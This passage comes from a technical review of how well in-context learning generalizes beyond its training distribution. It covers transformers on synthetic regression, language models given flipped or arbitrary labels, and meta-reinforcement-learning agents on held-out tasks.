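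Goddard and colleagues conclude that $\hat w$ always lies in the cap. More exactly, an average of points on the cap usually lies inside the sphere, but it stays on the cap's side of the plane that cuts off the cap.

Suppose the cap extends 120° from the pole and the true vector $w^*$ is 175° from the pole. The inputs have unit variance in every direction, so the expected squared error, excluding noise, is the squared distance between $\hat w$ and $w^*$. The component of $\hat w$ along the pole's axis is at least −0.5, while that of $w^*$ is −0.996, so the error is at least 0.496², or about 0.25, for any prompt. With many examples and little noise, the posterior concentrates on the nearest vector in the cap, 55° from $w^*$. The error is then $2-2\cos 55^\circ$, or about 0.85, compared with 1 for a predictor that always answers zero.

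Goddard and colleagues counted a transformer as generalizing to the far side if its error there was below 0.04, or 1% of the maximum. A transformer that does this after training on a 120° cap cannot be doing Bayesian inference with that cap as its prior. Transformers trained on caps of 45° or more already generalized further than such a prior allows, though not well. Goddard and colleagues left open what prior, if any, would reproduce the transformers' behaviour.

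The training objective is a likely reason for the departure. Without noise, ten examples are enough to determine ten coefficients, so knowing the cap doesn't help after that. Training averages the error over all 50 positions in the prompt, but knowing the cap reduces the error only at the first ten or so. A wide cap also rules out fewer possible coefficients, so knowing it helps less.

### What specialists gain

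On short prompts from their own caps, the specialists beat ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting linear functions. Five examples cannot determine ten coefficients, but a specialist can use what its training vectors had in common to estimate the rest. This leads to errors outside the cap, where vectors don't share those features. The narrowest specialist, trained on a 15° cap, also did worse than least squares on long prompts inside its own cap. The generalists performed much like least squares, except that their error did not fall to zero after ten noise-free examples.

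To see how the width of the cap interacts with the number of training tasks, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 more models. They combined the twelve caps with ten list lengths, from 4 to 2,048 tasks, and trained four models for each combination. The results fell into three phases:

| Training tasks | New tasks inside the cap | Tasks on the far side |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | High error | High error |
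| Many, from a narrow cap | Low error | High error |
| Many, from a wide cap | Low error | Low error |

The boundary of the third phase is diagonal, so the cap width a model needs depends on how many tasks it trains on. A similar transition appeared at about 135° in a classification task. When the functions to learn were small neural networks, it appeared at about 60° or 135°, depending on how the researchers sampled the networks' parameters. But in every case, the test functions had the same form as the training functions.

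### Missing directions

A cap leaves out some vectors, but those it contains still vary in every direction. In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) removed whole directions by restricting the training inputs of 20-dimensional problems to a random 10-dimensional subspace. The transformers did well on inputs from that subspace but failed on inputs from the full space, which least squares handles easily. Restricting the coefficient vectors gave very similar results. Even on prompts like those in training, the transformers' error levelled off orders of magnitude above that of least squares, so they had evidently learned some other method.

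*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. It proves that a layer of linear attention, trained to its optimum, generalizes to every combination of the directions in its training tasks, even combinations with zero density in the training distribution. On tasks outside the span of those directions, its error grows with the task's angle from the span. Goddard's caps span all ten directions, while Hill's subspace spans only half of the 20.

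Taken at face value, the theorem implies that training on a 15° cap is enough, but it was not enough for Goddard's transformers. Training tasks affect linear attention only through their covariance, which describes how strongly they vary in each direction, so linear attention cannot represent a hole in the task distribution. A full transformer can, at least roughly, and the specialists seem to do so. Covering every direction therefore seems necessary but not sufficient for generalizing to all linear tasks.

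How *strongly* the training tasks vary in each direction matters too. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derived the exact error of linear attention when training and test tasks have different covariances. A simplified version of their measure of mismatch divides the test variance in each direction by the training variance. If training tasks have a variance of 4 in one direction and 1 in another, then by this measure, test variance in the second direction adds four times as much error as the same variance in the first. The full measure also accounts for noise, short prompts and a limited number of tasks.

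In a two-layer transformer with standard attention, the full measure had a rank correlation of 0.99 with test error. The simple ratio did nearly as well, at 0.96. The theory also shows that adding training tasks can raise the error if the test tasks lie in directions that training covers weakly. When training tasks are few, concentrating them in fewer directions than the test tasks occupy can work better, because the model then learns those directions properly.

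Changes of scale can also hurt performance. Goddard's transformers handled coefficient vectors shorter than those in training if the cap was at least 45° wide. But in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025), performance collapses when the outputs are larger or the inputs cover a wider range than in training, even though classical estimators remain exact in those settings. *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports a milder decline in a classification task. Tripling the size of a nuisance shift in the data cut accuracy from about 78% to 64%, and the correlation between the transformer's outputs and the optimal test statistic fell from 0.86 to 0.57.

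### New kinds of function

An early study, *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023), had more discouraging results. It trained one transformer on both straight lines and sine waves, and the model made good predictions for each. Given a weighted sum of a line and a wave, the model still did reasonably well if one dominated, but its predictions became erratic when both contributed substantially.

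They also tested waves whose frequencies were rare in training. The training waves had an average frequency of 1, and at most about 100 of a billion training sequences had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. Predictions were still good at moderately rare frequencies but poor at extremely rare ones. An ideal Bayesian learner would have predicted even the extremely rare waves well after enough examples, since their frequencies had non-zero probability in training.

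In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained separate transformers on linear functions, quadratic functions and small neural networks, then tested each on the other families. With enough examples in the prompt, each transformer's error approached that of the best function from the family it was trained on, fitted to those examples by ordinary gradient descent. Error also spiked for the transformers trained on linear and quadratic functions when the number of examples equalled the number of input dimensions, as is known to happen in linear fitting.

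On four unfamiliar kinds of function, including cubics and square roots, a transformer trained on all three families did about as well as the best of the three models trained on a single family. Wang and colleagues interpret this to mean that the transformer selects the known family that best fits the prompt and predicts from it. Training on more functions from the same family did not help with unfamiliar kinds.

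In one experiment, a transformer had to compute a linear function and then find the matching label among the examples. After training on a wide enough range of labels, it could use labels it had never seen. When the function was quadratic instead of linear, the transformer failed no matter how many labels it had trained on.

Theory supports this reading for the simplest models. *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* (Letey, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that linear attention trained on nonlinear functions learns only their linear part. The nonlinear part affects its error exactly as extra noise would.

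### Selection or learning?

After sufficiently diverse training, a transformer may choose a family of functions and then fit a new member of it to the examples. This would explain why it succeeds on the new vectors of Raventós and colleagues and on the far side of Goddard's sphere, where it would fail if it could only choose among individual training tasks or average them. It would also explain most of the failures on functions from unfamiliar families. However, the erratic predictions of Yadlowsky's model suggest that even the choice of family can break down between two candidates.

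Evidence from inside the networks is mixed. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) examines transformers trained on Markov chains, in which each symbol depends on the one before. One component computes an internal summary of the current task, which seems to encode the probability of each stored chain, even when it has room for the chain's full table of transition probabilities. This looks like selection among stored chains, but with enough training chains the same component can generalize to new ones.

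On balance, these transformers learn new tasks from examples if the tasks belong to a family they were trained on and vary in ways that training covered. There is little evidence that examples alone can teach them a new family. This limit is less strict when the training family is very flexible. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the transformer trained on functions computed by small neural networks did best on all four unfamiliar kinds of function, because such networks can approximate many curves.

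### New combinations

The most promising way past that limit is for transformers to combine familiar operations. In a parity task, the model must determine whether the number of ones at certain hidden positions in a string of bits is odd or even. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) reports that transformers fail on parity tasks they weren't trained on when they answer directly. When they write out intermediate steps, they become almost perfect on these new tasks as the number of training tasks grows. Each step is a familiar operation, much as in the split additions of Tong and colleagues.

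The prompt can also supply the steps. In *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (2025), transformers trained on prompts that give examples of the subtasks before examples of the combined task can solve combinations they have not seen. How well they do depends on how the prompt presents the examples. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) explains that, without such help, chaining functions is harder than adding or multiplying them because the inner function changes the range of inputs that the outer one receives.

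Some reported successes may not involve new tasks. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) warns that many positive results for models that answer directly may be artefacts of benchmark design. One risk is that different sequences of operations can compute the same function. If a model has trained on "add 2, then add 3", a test on "add 3, then add 2" uses a new sequence but has the same correct answers.

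## What do language models do when examples contradict what they already expect?

Researchers can control which tasks are new to a small transformer, but not which are new to a language model pretrained on much of the internet. They can instead choose a task for which pretraining strongly favors certain answers, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and write a prompt whose examples contradict those answers. The model's next answer then depends on whether the prompt or pretraining has more influence.

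### A flipped prompt

In this prompt, every label is the opposite of the truth.

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| Warm, funny and beautifully acted. | negative |
| I wanted my money back after ten minutes. | positive |
| A dull script and an even duller ending. | positive |
| The best film I have seen this year. | ? |

The missing label would be "positive" if the model relied on the word's usual meaning, learned in pretraining, and "negative" if it followed the three examples. Some tests use arbitrary labels instead, such as "foo" and "bar". The model can still use what it knows about good and bad reviews, but it has to work out from the examples which label means good and which means bad.

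*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) distinguishes task recognition from task learning. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the inputs and labels, without using how they are paired, and then answers from what it learned in pretraining. In task learning, it learns a new mapping from the pairs. With ordinary labels, both lead to the same answer, so a high score doesn't show which one the model used. Recognition isn't enough when the labels are arbitrary, and it leads to wrong answers when they are flipped.

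Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, write the contest between prior and evidence as a sum. For a prompt $x$ and two candidate rules,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{flipped}\mid x)}{P(\text{ordinary}\mid x)}=\log\frac{P(\text{flipped})}{P(\text{ordinary})}+\log\frac{P(x\mid\text{flipped})}{P(x\mid\text{ordinary})}.$$

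Suppose a learner starts out 1,000 to 1 in favour of the ordinary rule and allows for one wrong label in five under either rule. A flipped label then has a probability of 0.8 under the flipped rule and 0.2 under the ordinary one, so each flipped example multiplies the odds of the flipped rule by 4. An ideal learner would give the flipped rule a probability of about 6% after three examples, 51% after five and 94% after seven. It would still answer "positive" to the prompt above, but two or three more flipped examples would change its answer.

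### Do the labels matter at all?

An early result suggested that language models hardly use the pairing of texts and labels in their examples. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six models with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters, scoring the answers in two ways. They used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, but ran the two largest models on only six of them. Each prompt normally contained 16 examples. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points. In most setups, taking the example texts from an unrelated source did more harm, lowering performance by 3 to 16 points. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing the model which task it was facing.

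One of the six was MetaICL, which researchers had deliberately meta-trained to learn from examples. Random labels reduced its performance the least, by between 0.1 and 0.9 points. Min and colleagues concluded that meta-training had encouraged the model to ignore the mapping from inputs to labels. That makes sense if the labels in its training tasks mostly had their usual meanings, because the model could then have done those tasks just by recognising them.

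Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) disputed this in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*. They tested Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models on nine tasks, with every number of examples that fit in the prompt, and looked at the models' probabilities as well as their answers. When a model beat guessing with correct labels, random labels almost always made its predictions worse. Llama 2 70B got worse on all nine tasks. The damage grew with the number of examples and the size of the model, so much of it did not show up in earlier tests, which used 16 examples and mostly smaller models.

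They also built a task from private messages between two of the researchers, which no model could have seen in training, and asked the models who had written each message. All but one of the models did better than chance. Pretraining may have included other authorship puzzles, but the models could only have learned these two people's styles from the prompt.

### Model size and instruction tuning

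In the best-known flip test, Wei and colleagues gave models from five families 16 examples per class and flipped a growing share of the labels (*Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, 2023). They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that perfectly followed a complete flip would get 0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 went from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all of them flipped, so it followed the complete flip about three times out of four. Small models barely changed their answers. Even GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, fell only to about the level of guessing.

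Larger models also did better when the examples were labeled "foo" and "bar". On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM did no better than chance with 8 or 62 billion parameters, but much better with 540 billion.

Instruction tuning, which means further training on tasks phrased as instructions, apparently made PaLM better at learning mappings but also even more reliant on the usual meanings of words. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version, was better than PaLM at learning arbitrary labels, by 9.6 points at the smallest size. But its accuracy on flipped labels never fell below chance, whereas PaLM's fell to 31%. Instruction tuning can't always have this effect, since text-davinci-002 belongs to a family that OpenAI had also tuned to follow instructions.

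The choice of training tasks probably explains part of this. Flan-PaLM was tuned on natural labels, which reward a model for relying on their usual meanings. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training on arbitrary symbols instead restored the ability to follow flipped labels at every model size tested. None of the training examples had flipped labels; the models had learned only that the prompt can determine what a label means.

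Researchers still disagree about how sharp the effect of size is. Kossen and colleagues found that smaller models do shift towards flipped labels, and they argue that accuracy can hide this because a model's probabilities can change a lot before its top answer does. Some evidence suggests that task recognition and task learning are separate processes inside the network. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces them to different attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in the text. Removing the recognition heads stopped models from recognising the task, while removing the learning heads mainly reduced accuracy. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition is associated with worse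 in-context learning.

### Hundreds of examples

When Kossen and colleagues flipped the labels, the models' accuracy rose above guessing, but they stayed much less certain than they were with ordinary labels. Their certainty then levelled off. The researchers concluded that pretraining has a lasting effect on label preferences that examples in the prompt cannot overcome. They could not test longer prompts because the models had no room for more examples.

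Longer context windows soon made that possible. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) devised a test, later adopted by Bigelow and colleagues, in which a model labels the sentiment of sentences from financial news. They rotated the three labels, so that "negative" became "neutral", "neutral" became "positive" and "positive" became "negative". With few examples, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did far worse on the rotated labels than on the ordinary ones. As the number of examples grew into the hundreds and towards 2,000, its accuracy on the rotated labels nearly matched its accuracy on the ordinary ones, so the plateau was not a general limit of in-context learning. The model's confidence first dropped and then rose steeply, as one would expect if it had to abandon one rule before it could settle on another.

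Bigelow and colleagues found that a much smaller model, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (8 billion parameters), also learned the rotated labels, though it needed many examples. In their main experiments, the probability of following the examples traced an S-shaped curve, as the formula predicts, but the formula fits only if evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. If evidence grew with the square root of the number of examples, the learner in the film example would need 25 examples instead of five to reach even odds, and about 100 instead of ten to reach 1,000 to 1. An ideal Bayesian learner would count each independent example in full. A strong prior, discounted evidence, or both can therefore make a model slow to follow flipped labels.

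Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. After giving eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters up to eight examples with flipped labels, Krishna Kumar concluded that models of this size cannot flip their labels. The paper's main figure is an "override rate" of exactly zero, but that rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which no answer can do. The share of answers that matched the flipped label is more informative. For the same Llama model, with eight examples, it was about 52% on two sets of film reviews and 21% on news topics.

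On the film reviews, one flipped example lowered the model's accuracy by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. The model appears to be halfway up the S-shaped curve. It learned the rotated labels in financial news when it had more examples, so the eight-example result probably reflects too little evidence rather than a fixed barrier.

### Newer models and harder tests

Other recent tests count against a sharp size threshold. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) includes state-space models, which compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory instead of looking back at it. Models with little more than a billion parameters learned flipped labels on tasks such as hate-speech detection. Models that rely on attention still gained the most from additional examples.

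Prompting does not always work as well. One task in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) is to decide whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. When "yes" and "no" swapped meanings, prompting alone did very badly. Fine-tuning the weights did much better, especially when the prompts used for fine-tuning contained examples.

The newest evidence comes from models that read images. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, edited pictures to contradict expectations, for instance by giving a peacock three legs. Models often answer two when asked how many legs they see. Adding 16 correctly labelled examples to the prompt, a mix of ordinary and edited pictures, raised accuracy on the edited pictures by 27.2 points for the largest Qwen3-VL model (235 billion parameters) and by 15.1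 points for the 32-billion version. Accuracy on ordinary pictures changed by less than 3 points in either model.

Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less, and their gains were less specific to the edited pictures. This agrees with the older finding that larger models make more use of examples, although this test is easier. Its examples show the model that it should look at the picture, and they don't contradict the meaning of any word.

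The examples also can't make up for a missing or weak ability. On the hardest task, counting legs on the edited animals, accuracy with examples rose from 4.2% to 35.8% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 21.3% to 70.1% for Google's Gemma-4 31B.

Wang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from reasoning, even though it lets a model write out a rule before applying it. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL did about as well as the ordinary one, and reasoning helped the small Gemma-4 model but not the large one. However, the researchers allowed only 1,024 tokens and had expected written reasoning to help little with pictures. These results leave open how the leading models of late 2026 would do on the original flip test, where a reasoning model could simply note that the labels are reversed.

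### When the expectation is the better guide

Flip tests count a model as successful when it follows its examples, but in practice the examples may be wrong. If three of 16 film reviews are mislabeled by accident, the learner in the film example should keep the ordinary rule, because the 13 correct labels far outweigh the three mistakes. A model that copied the errors would classify reviews less accurately.

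The right response is harder to determine when every label is wrong. Suppose someone accidentally swaps two spreadsheet columns and pastes the result into a prompt, wanting the true sentiment. Someone else reverses the labels on purpose and wants the reversed answer. The two prompts could be identical, so the examples are equally probable under both explanations and, by Bayes' rule, don't change the odds between them. More examples can show that the labels are reversed, but not whether the writer meant it. A written instruction could make the writer's intention clear, but Kossen and colleagues found that telling models about the flip helped at first and made no difference once the prompt contained enough examples.

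Models can also make mistakes by following examples too readily. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) gave six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight examples that all had the same label, such as "cat", and then a description of a dog. Accuracy was 12% or less in every model, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples were balanced. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat" and zero when all eight were. In one Llama model, the middle layers still encoded the right answer almost every time, but later layers overrode it.

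"Always answer cat" fits all eight examples, so the models' answers were not unreasonable. Liu argues that a second result is harder to reconcile with Bayesian inference. When the labels were a mixture of nonsense words, the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". But a Bayesian learner could do the same if it had learned that answers nearly always come from the labels in the prompt.

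Larger models can therefore do worse when the examples are bad. Wang and colleagues gave their models 32 simple pictures with shuffled labels. The accuracy of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 81.1% to 57.5%, while the 2-billion version's fell only from 63.7% to 63.4%. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) offers a theoretical reason. In its analysis, smaller models concentrate on the most important features of a task, while larger ones also pick up minor features, so noise distracts them more easily. The sensitivity that helps a large model follow deliberately flipped labels thus also makes it more likely to be misled by accidental flips.

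When Kossen and colleagues switched from one labelling rule to the other partway through a prompt, models favoured the more recent rule, even after seeing equal numbers of examples of each. The researchers count this as a departure from conventional learning, which would treat all the examples alike. Favouring recent examples would be sensible, however, for a learner whose training text often changed topic or speaker midway.

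### What nobody can see in the training text

All these judgements depend on a prior that nobody can inspect. The internet contains sarcasm, games in which yes means no, badly labelled datasets and papers about flipped labels. A model that follows flipped labels may therefore have learned a new mapping, or it may have recognised a rare pattern from its training data. Flipped labels are unusual, but nobody can show that they lie outside the support of the pretraining distribution.

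When a model fails to adopt the flipped rule, the reason is just as ambiguous. It might give the rule a tiny prior probability, it might expect labels to be unreliable, or its network might only roughly approximate Bayesian inference. These causes can produce very different behaviour. If the learner in the film example expected one wrong label in 100 instead of one in five, each flipped label would multiply the odds by 99, and two examples would overturn a 1,000-to-1 prior. Bigelow and colleagues can estimate a model's prior odds from its answers, but this doesn't reveal how often such tasks occurred in the training text, and later rounds of training may have changed the odds.

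Researchers have to infer a model's expectations from its answers. Wang and colleagues replaced pictures with captions that named an object but gave no hint of which way it was facing, then asked a model for the direction. From the captions alone, the model was right for 42.1% of the ordinary pictures and 2.7% of the edited ones, compared with 16.7% for guessing. This confirms that the model preferred common poses, but doesn't show how much of the training data would have to be different for the preference to disappear.

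Other tests avoid the model's existing expectations. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses made-up vocabulary, with "blimontar glemorax" standing for a red hat, and requires that models do no better than chance without examples. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) disguises familiar tasks with substitution ciphers. Such tests give cleaner evidence of task learning, but less evidence of how a model gives up a belief it already holds.

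Not knowing the pretraining distribution also makes it hard to choose good examples. In *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026) worked out the best prompts for predictors whose training distribution they controlled. In one case, the training coins landed heads with probability 0.2 or 0.7, and the target was the 0.7 coin. The best prompt was all heads, rather than a typical run with about 70% heads, because any tail would be evidence for the 0.2 coin. Someone who did not know about the 0.2 coin would have no reason to try this. Similarly, a language model that fails to follow a few natural-looking examples might have followed a less natural set.

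## How well do meta-reinforcement-learning agents do beyond the tasks they trained on?

A reinforcement-learning agent has to collect evidence by acting, whereas a language model receives it in the prompt. The agent may fail on a new task because it never makes the informative observations, draws the wrong conclusion from them, or lacks the skill to act on the right one. Published scores seldom distinguish between these causes. The scores are also hard to compare because papers use "unseen" for both new road layouts and entirely new kinds of task.

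### Failure on familiar tasks

A low score on an unfamiliar task is weak evidence of poor generalization unless the agent does well on familiar tasks. *Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) tested IMPALA and V-MPO, two agents that were then among the strongest, on a video game in which the player dips stones into potions to raise the stones' value. Each episode has ten rounds. A hidden "chemistry" determines what each potion does to each stone, and it changes only between episodes.

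But some rules always hold. Potions come in fixed pairs with opposite effects, so if the red potion makes a stone bigger, the green one makes it smaller. A player that knows these rules can work out much of a new chemistry in the first round and use it in the other nine.

The test episodes came from the same generator as the training episodes, so every test task was inside the training distribution.

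| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| IMPALA | 140.2 |
| Simple rule: try potions at random until a stone reaches its top value | 145.7 |
| V-MPO, version without graphics | 155.4 |
| V-MPO | 156.2 |
| Ideal Bayesian player | 284.4 |

V-MPO barely beat the simple rule even after training on a billion episodes of the version that gave it a list of stones and potions instead of images. The game has only 167,424 chemistries, so each one came up about 6,000 times on average.

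The agent's actions usually revealed the chemistry, but it did not use this information, and it used about as many potions in the last round as in the first. When the researchers added the chemistry to its input, it came close to the ideal player. Another version also came close with no help in testing, after being trained to predict how many stones and potions of each type were present as well as to earn reward. The network was evidently able to infer a chemistry, but training on reward alone had not taught it to do so.

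If someone had tested the original agent only on a game with new rules, such as one in which potions no longer come in pairs, its low score would have looked like a failure to generalize. But the agent had never learned about the pairs.

### Why the usual benchmarks were narrow

Wang and colleagues built Alchemy partly because popular benchmarks required little inference. In the usual tests with MuJoCo, a physics simulator, the tasks differed in a single hidden quantity, such as the position of a goal, which an agent can find without planning any experiments. Atari games are more varied, but nobody can specify what the games have in common, so it is unclear what practice on some of them should teach an agent about the next.

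Meta-World, a suite of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, includes a narrow test and a broad one. The narrow test, ML1, uses one skill, such as opening a drawer, and varies the position of the goal, which is hidden from the agent. The broad test, ML45, trains an agent on 45 skills and tests it on the other five: picking an object from a bin, closing a box, locking a door, unlocking a door and inserting the hand into a hole. Papers may report either as adaptation to unseen tasks. A good ML1 score shows that an agent can find a new goal for a skill it already has, but it is little evidence of how the agent would do on ML45.

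### New tasks of a known kind

Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) reported the broadest recent test in *Vintix II*. They trained a 928-million-parameter transformer on 209 tasks from ten domains and held out another 46. In each training example, the network received a shuffled set of past steps from one task and predicted what an expert demonstrator would do in a given situation.

They tested the network both with an empty context, which it filled with its own experience, and with 2,500 steps recorded from the demonstrator. A score of 0 matches random actions, and 1 matches the demonstrator. The table gives the lowest and highest task scores for nine of the domains.

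| Domain | New in testing | Kind of shift | Empty context | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive (driving) | Road layouts | Known kind | 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| CityLearn (home energy) | Two further months | Known kind | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| SinerGym (heating and cooling) | Mixed weather, after hot and cool | Known kind | −0.1 to 1.2 | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| MuJoCo (moving and balancing) | Higher viscosity, gravity changed by 10% | Beyond the trained range | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
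| Industrial Benchmark | Setpoints of 80 to 100, after 0 to 75 | Beyond the trained range | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| Meta-World (robot arm) | Five skills | New tasks | 0.0 to 0.6 | 0.0 to 1.0 |
| Kinetix (physics puzzles) | Six puzzles | New tasks | 0.0 to 1.0 | −0.1 to 1.0 |
| HumEnv (humanoid body) | Three movements | New tasks | 0.0 to 0.2 | 0.0 to 0.2 |
| Bi-DexHands (two robot hands) | Four skills | New tasks | −1.3 to 0.3 | −1.2 to 0.3 |

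On tasks of a known kind, the agent mostly did well even with an empty context. The worst exception was controlling one building's climate in September, where it scored −0.1 in mixed weather. But it also scored about zero that month in the hot and cool weather it had trained on, so the new weather probably didn't cause the low score.

The same thing happened on Meta-World's 45 training skills. With new goal positions and an empty context, the agent averaged 85% of the demonstrator's score but scored zero on five of the skills. When given demonstrations, it matched the demonstrator on all five. It could perform these skills but could not discover from its own experience which one the task required.

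Polubarov and colleagues report that agents did about as well with an empty context as with demonstrations in eight of the ten domains. This result is less impressive in HumEnv and most of Kinetix, where the two scores are close only because both are low.

### New combinations

In *Scaling to Adapt*, Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a world model, a network that predicts what an action will do, on new combinations of rules. In their grid game, a hidden rule changes the effect of each command. For example, one rule turns every move by 90 degrees, and another adds a wind that pushes the agent south. They trained the model on nine single rules and tested it on ten pairs of rules that had not appeared together in training. The weights stayed fixed during testing, so the model could learn about the current pair only from recorded steps in its context.

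The model correctly predicted the agent's next position 31.6% of the time with no recorded steps as context, and 69.3% of the time with 256 steps. In a separate set of runs, a planner that used the model's predictions to reach a goal succeeded in 7.7% of tasks without context and in 42.3% with it.

The model relied on the context even when it was misleading. When the researchers supplied steps recorded under the wrong rule, accuracy fell to 22.0%, compared with 31.8% with no context, and the planner's success rate fell to 2.4%. Steps recorded under the right rule on a different map improved prediction as much as steps from the same map, so the model was using the effects of actions and not just recognising the scene.

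In a second game, with keys and doors, training included some pairs and triples of rules. Accuracy on unseen combinations rose from 23.2% to 94.4%. Practice at combining rules may explain the better result, though the two games also differ in other ways.

### Parameters outside the trained range

*Vintix II* reports its agent's scores relative to a demonstrator's, so the agent's near-perfect scores under altered physics can mean that both did badly. On one balancing task, the demonstrator scored 1,000 under normal physics but 222 under altered physics. The agent's normalised score of 0.8 on the altered version therefore corresponds to about 180 points, compared with 1,000 on the training version.

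Yan and colleagues measured accuracy directly, in tests that each left one variant of a known rule out of training. In one set, commands moved the agent one, two or three cells. A model trained without the two-cell rule reached 87.8% accuracy on it with 256 recorded steps. A model trained without the three-cell rule, which is outside the range of the other two, reached only 67.3%. A model trained without a one-cell rule reached 100% on it, probably because most of the other training rules also moved the agent one cell at a time.

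One test used a gate that blocks sideways moves in even-numbered rows. The models had trained on other gates, including one for odd-numbered rows. With 256 recorded steps, their overall accuracy on the new gate rose from 66.8% to 87.3%. But on moves that the gate should have blocked, accuracy fell from 52.6% to 0.4%, because they predicted that the agent would pass through.

Blocked moves made up about 12% of the test questions, and the model got nearly all the others right. Its average score improved even though it got worse on blocked moves, the only new part of the task. It behaved as though there were no gate. It seems to have settled on ordinary movement because that was a familiar rule and fitted most of the evidence, much as the learner with two kinds of coin settled on a bias of 0.6 when given a fair coin.

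An agent can fail in a similar way when its training leaves out some goal positions. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used a task much like the circle example, with a hidden wind added. Training covered every wind direction but no goals in the upper-left quarter. A conventional meta-trained agent did well on new goals in the other three quarters but much worse on goals in the upper-left.

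Their own agent, MetaBFM, did much better there. It also practises behaviours for many possible rewards without receiving any reward, and on a new task it can look for the behaviour that best fits the rewards it observes. In the missing quarter it kept improving for more than 20 attempts, although each training task had lasted only three.

A task's difficulty can also fall outside the trained range. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) meta-trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to use up to three attempts at a task. After each failed attempt, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. They compared this method, LaMer, with ordinary reinforcement learning, which treats every attempt as independent.

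LaMer solved 74.4% of MineSweeper boards within three attempts, while the best ordinary method solved 55.1%. LaMer was behind on the first attempt, with 44.1% against 52.0%, so its advantage came from learning between attempts. When the researchers added more mines than in training, both methods got worse, and LaMer's lead fell to about 5 points on the hardest boards. The lead shrank less in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, from about 12 points on familiar boards to 10 on those with the most boxes.

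### New tasks and new rewards

Jiang and colleagues also tested LaMer on new types of task in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator. They trained on four types and held out two.

| Task type | Used in training? | Prompting only | Ordinary reinforcement learning | LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place | Yes | 91.9% | 95.5% | 97.7% |
| Examine under a light | Yes | 52.9% | 83.0% | 100.0% |
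| Clean and place | Yes | 48.4% | 67.9% | 90.2% |
| Heat and place | Yes | 44.8% | 86.6% | 89.5% |
| Cool and place | No | 42.8% | 58.1% | 81.0% |
| Pick up two and place | No | 21.2% | 36.0% | 50.2% |

On average, LaMer outperforms ordinary reinforcement learning by about 11 points on the familiar task types and 19 on the new ones. The comparison is reasonably fair, since both methods used the same number of attempts per training update, though LaMer took about twice as long to train.

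However, the new task types are close to the old ones. Cooling an apple means taking it to the fridge instead of the microwave, and placing two objects means doing a familiar task twice. The model's pretraining text also described kitchens, so the new types are "unseen" only in the sense that the reinforcement learning did not include them.

Meta-World's five held-out skills are further from the training tasks. With an empty context, the *Vintix II* agent scored 0.6 on locking a door, 0.2 on unlocking one, 0.1 on inserting the hand, and zero on both picking from a bin and closing a box. With demonstrations, it scored between 0.9 and 1.0 on the first three and still zero on the other two.

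Demonstrations show the agent what to do without trial and error, so poor exploration seems to have been the main obstacle on the first three skills. On the other two, the agent failed even after seeing the solution. The two-handed tasks were harder still. The agent sometimes did worse than random actions, and demonstrations helped noticeably on only one of the four.

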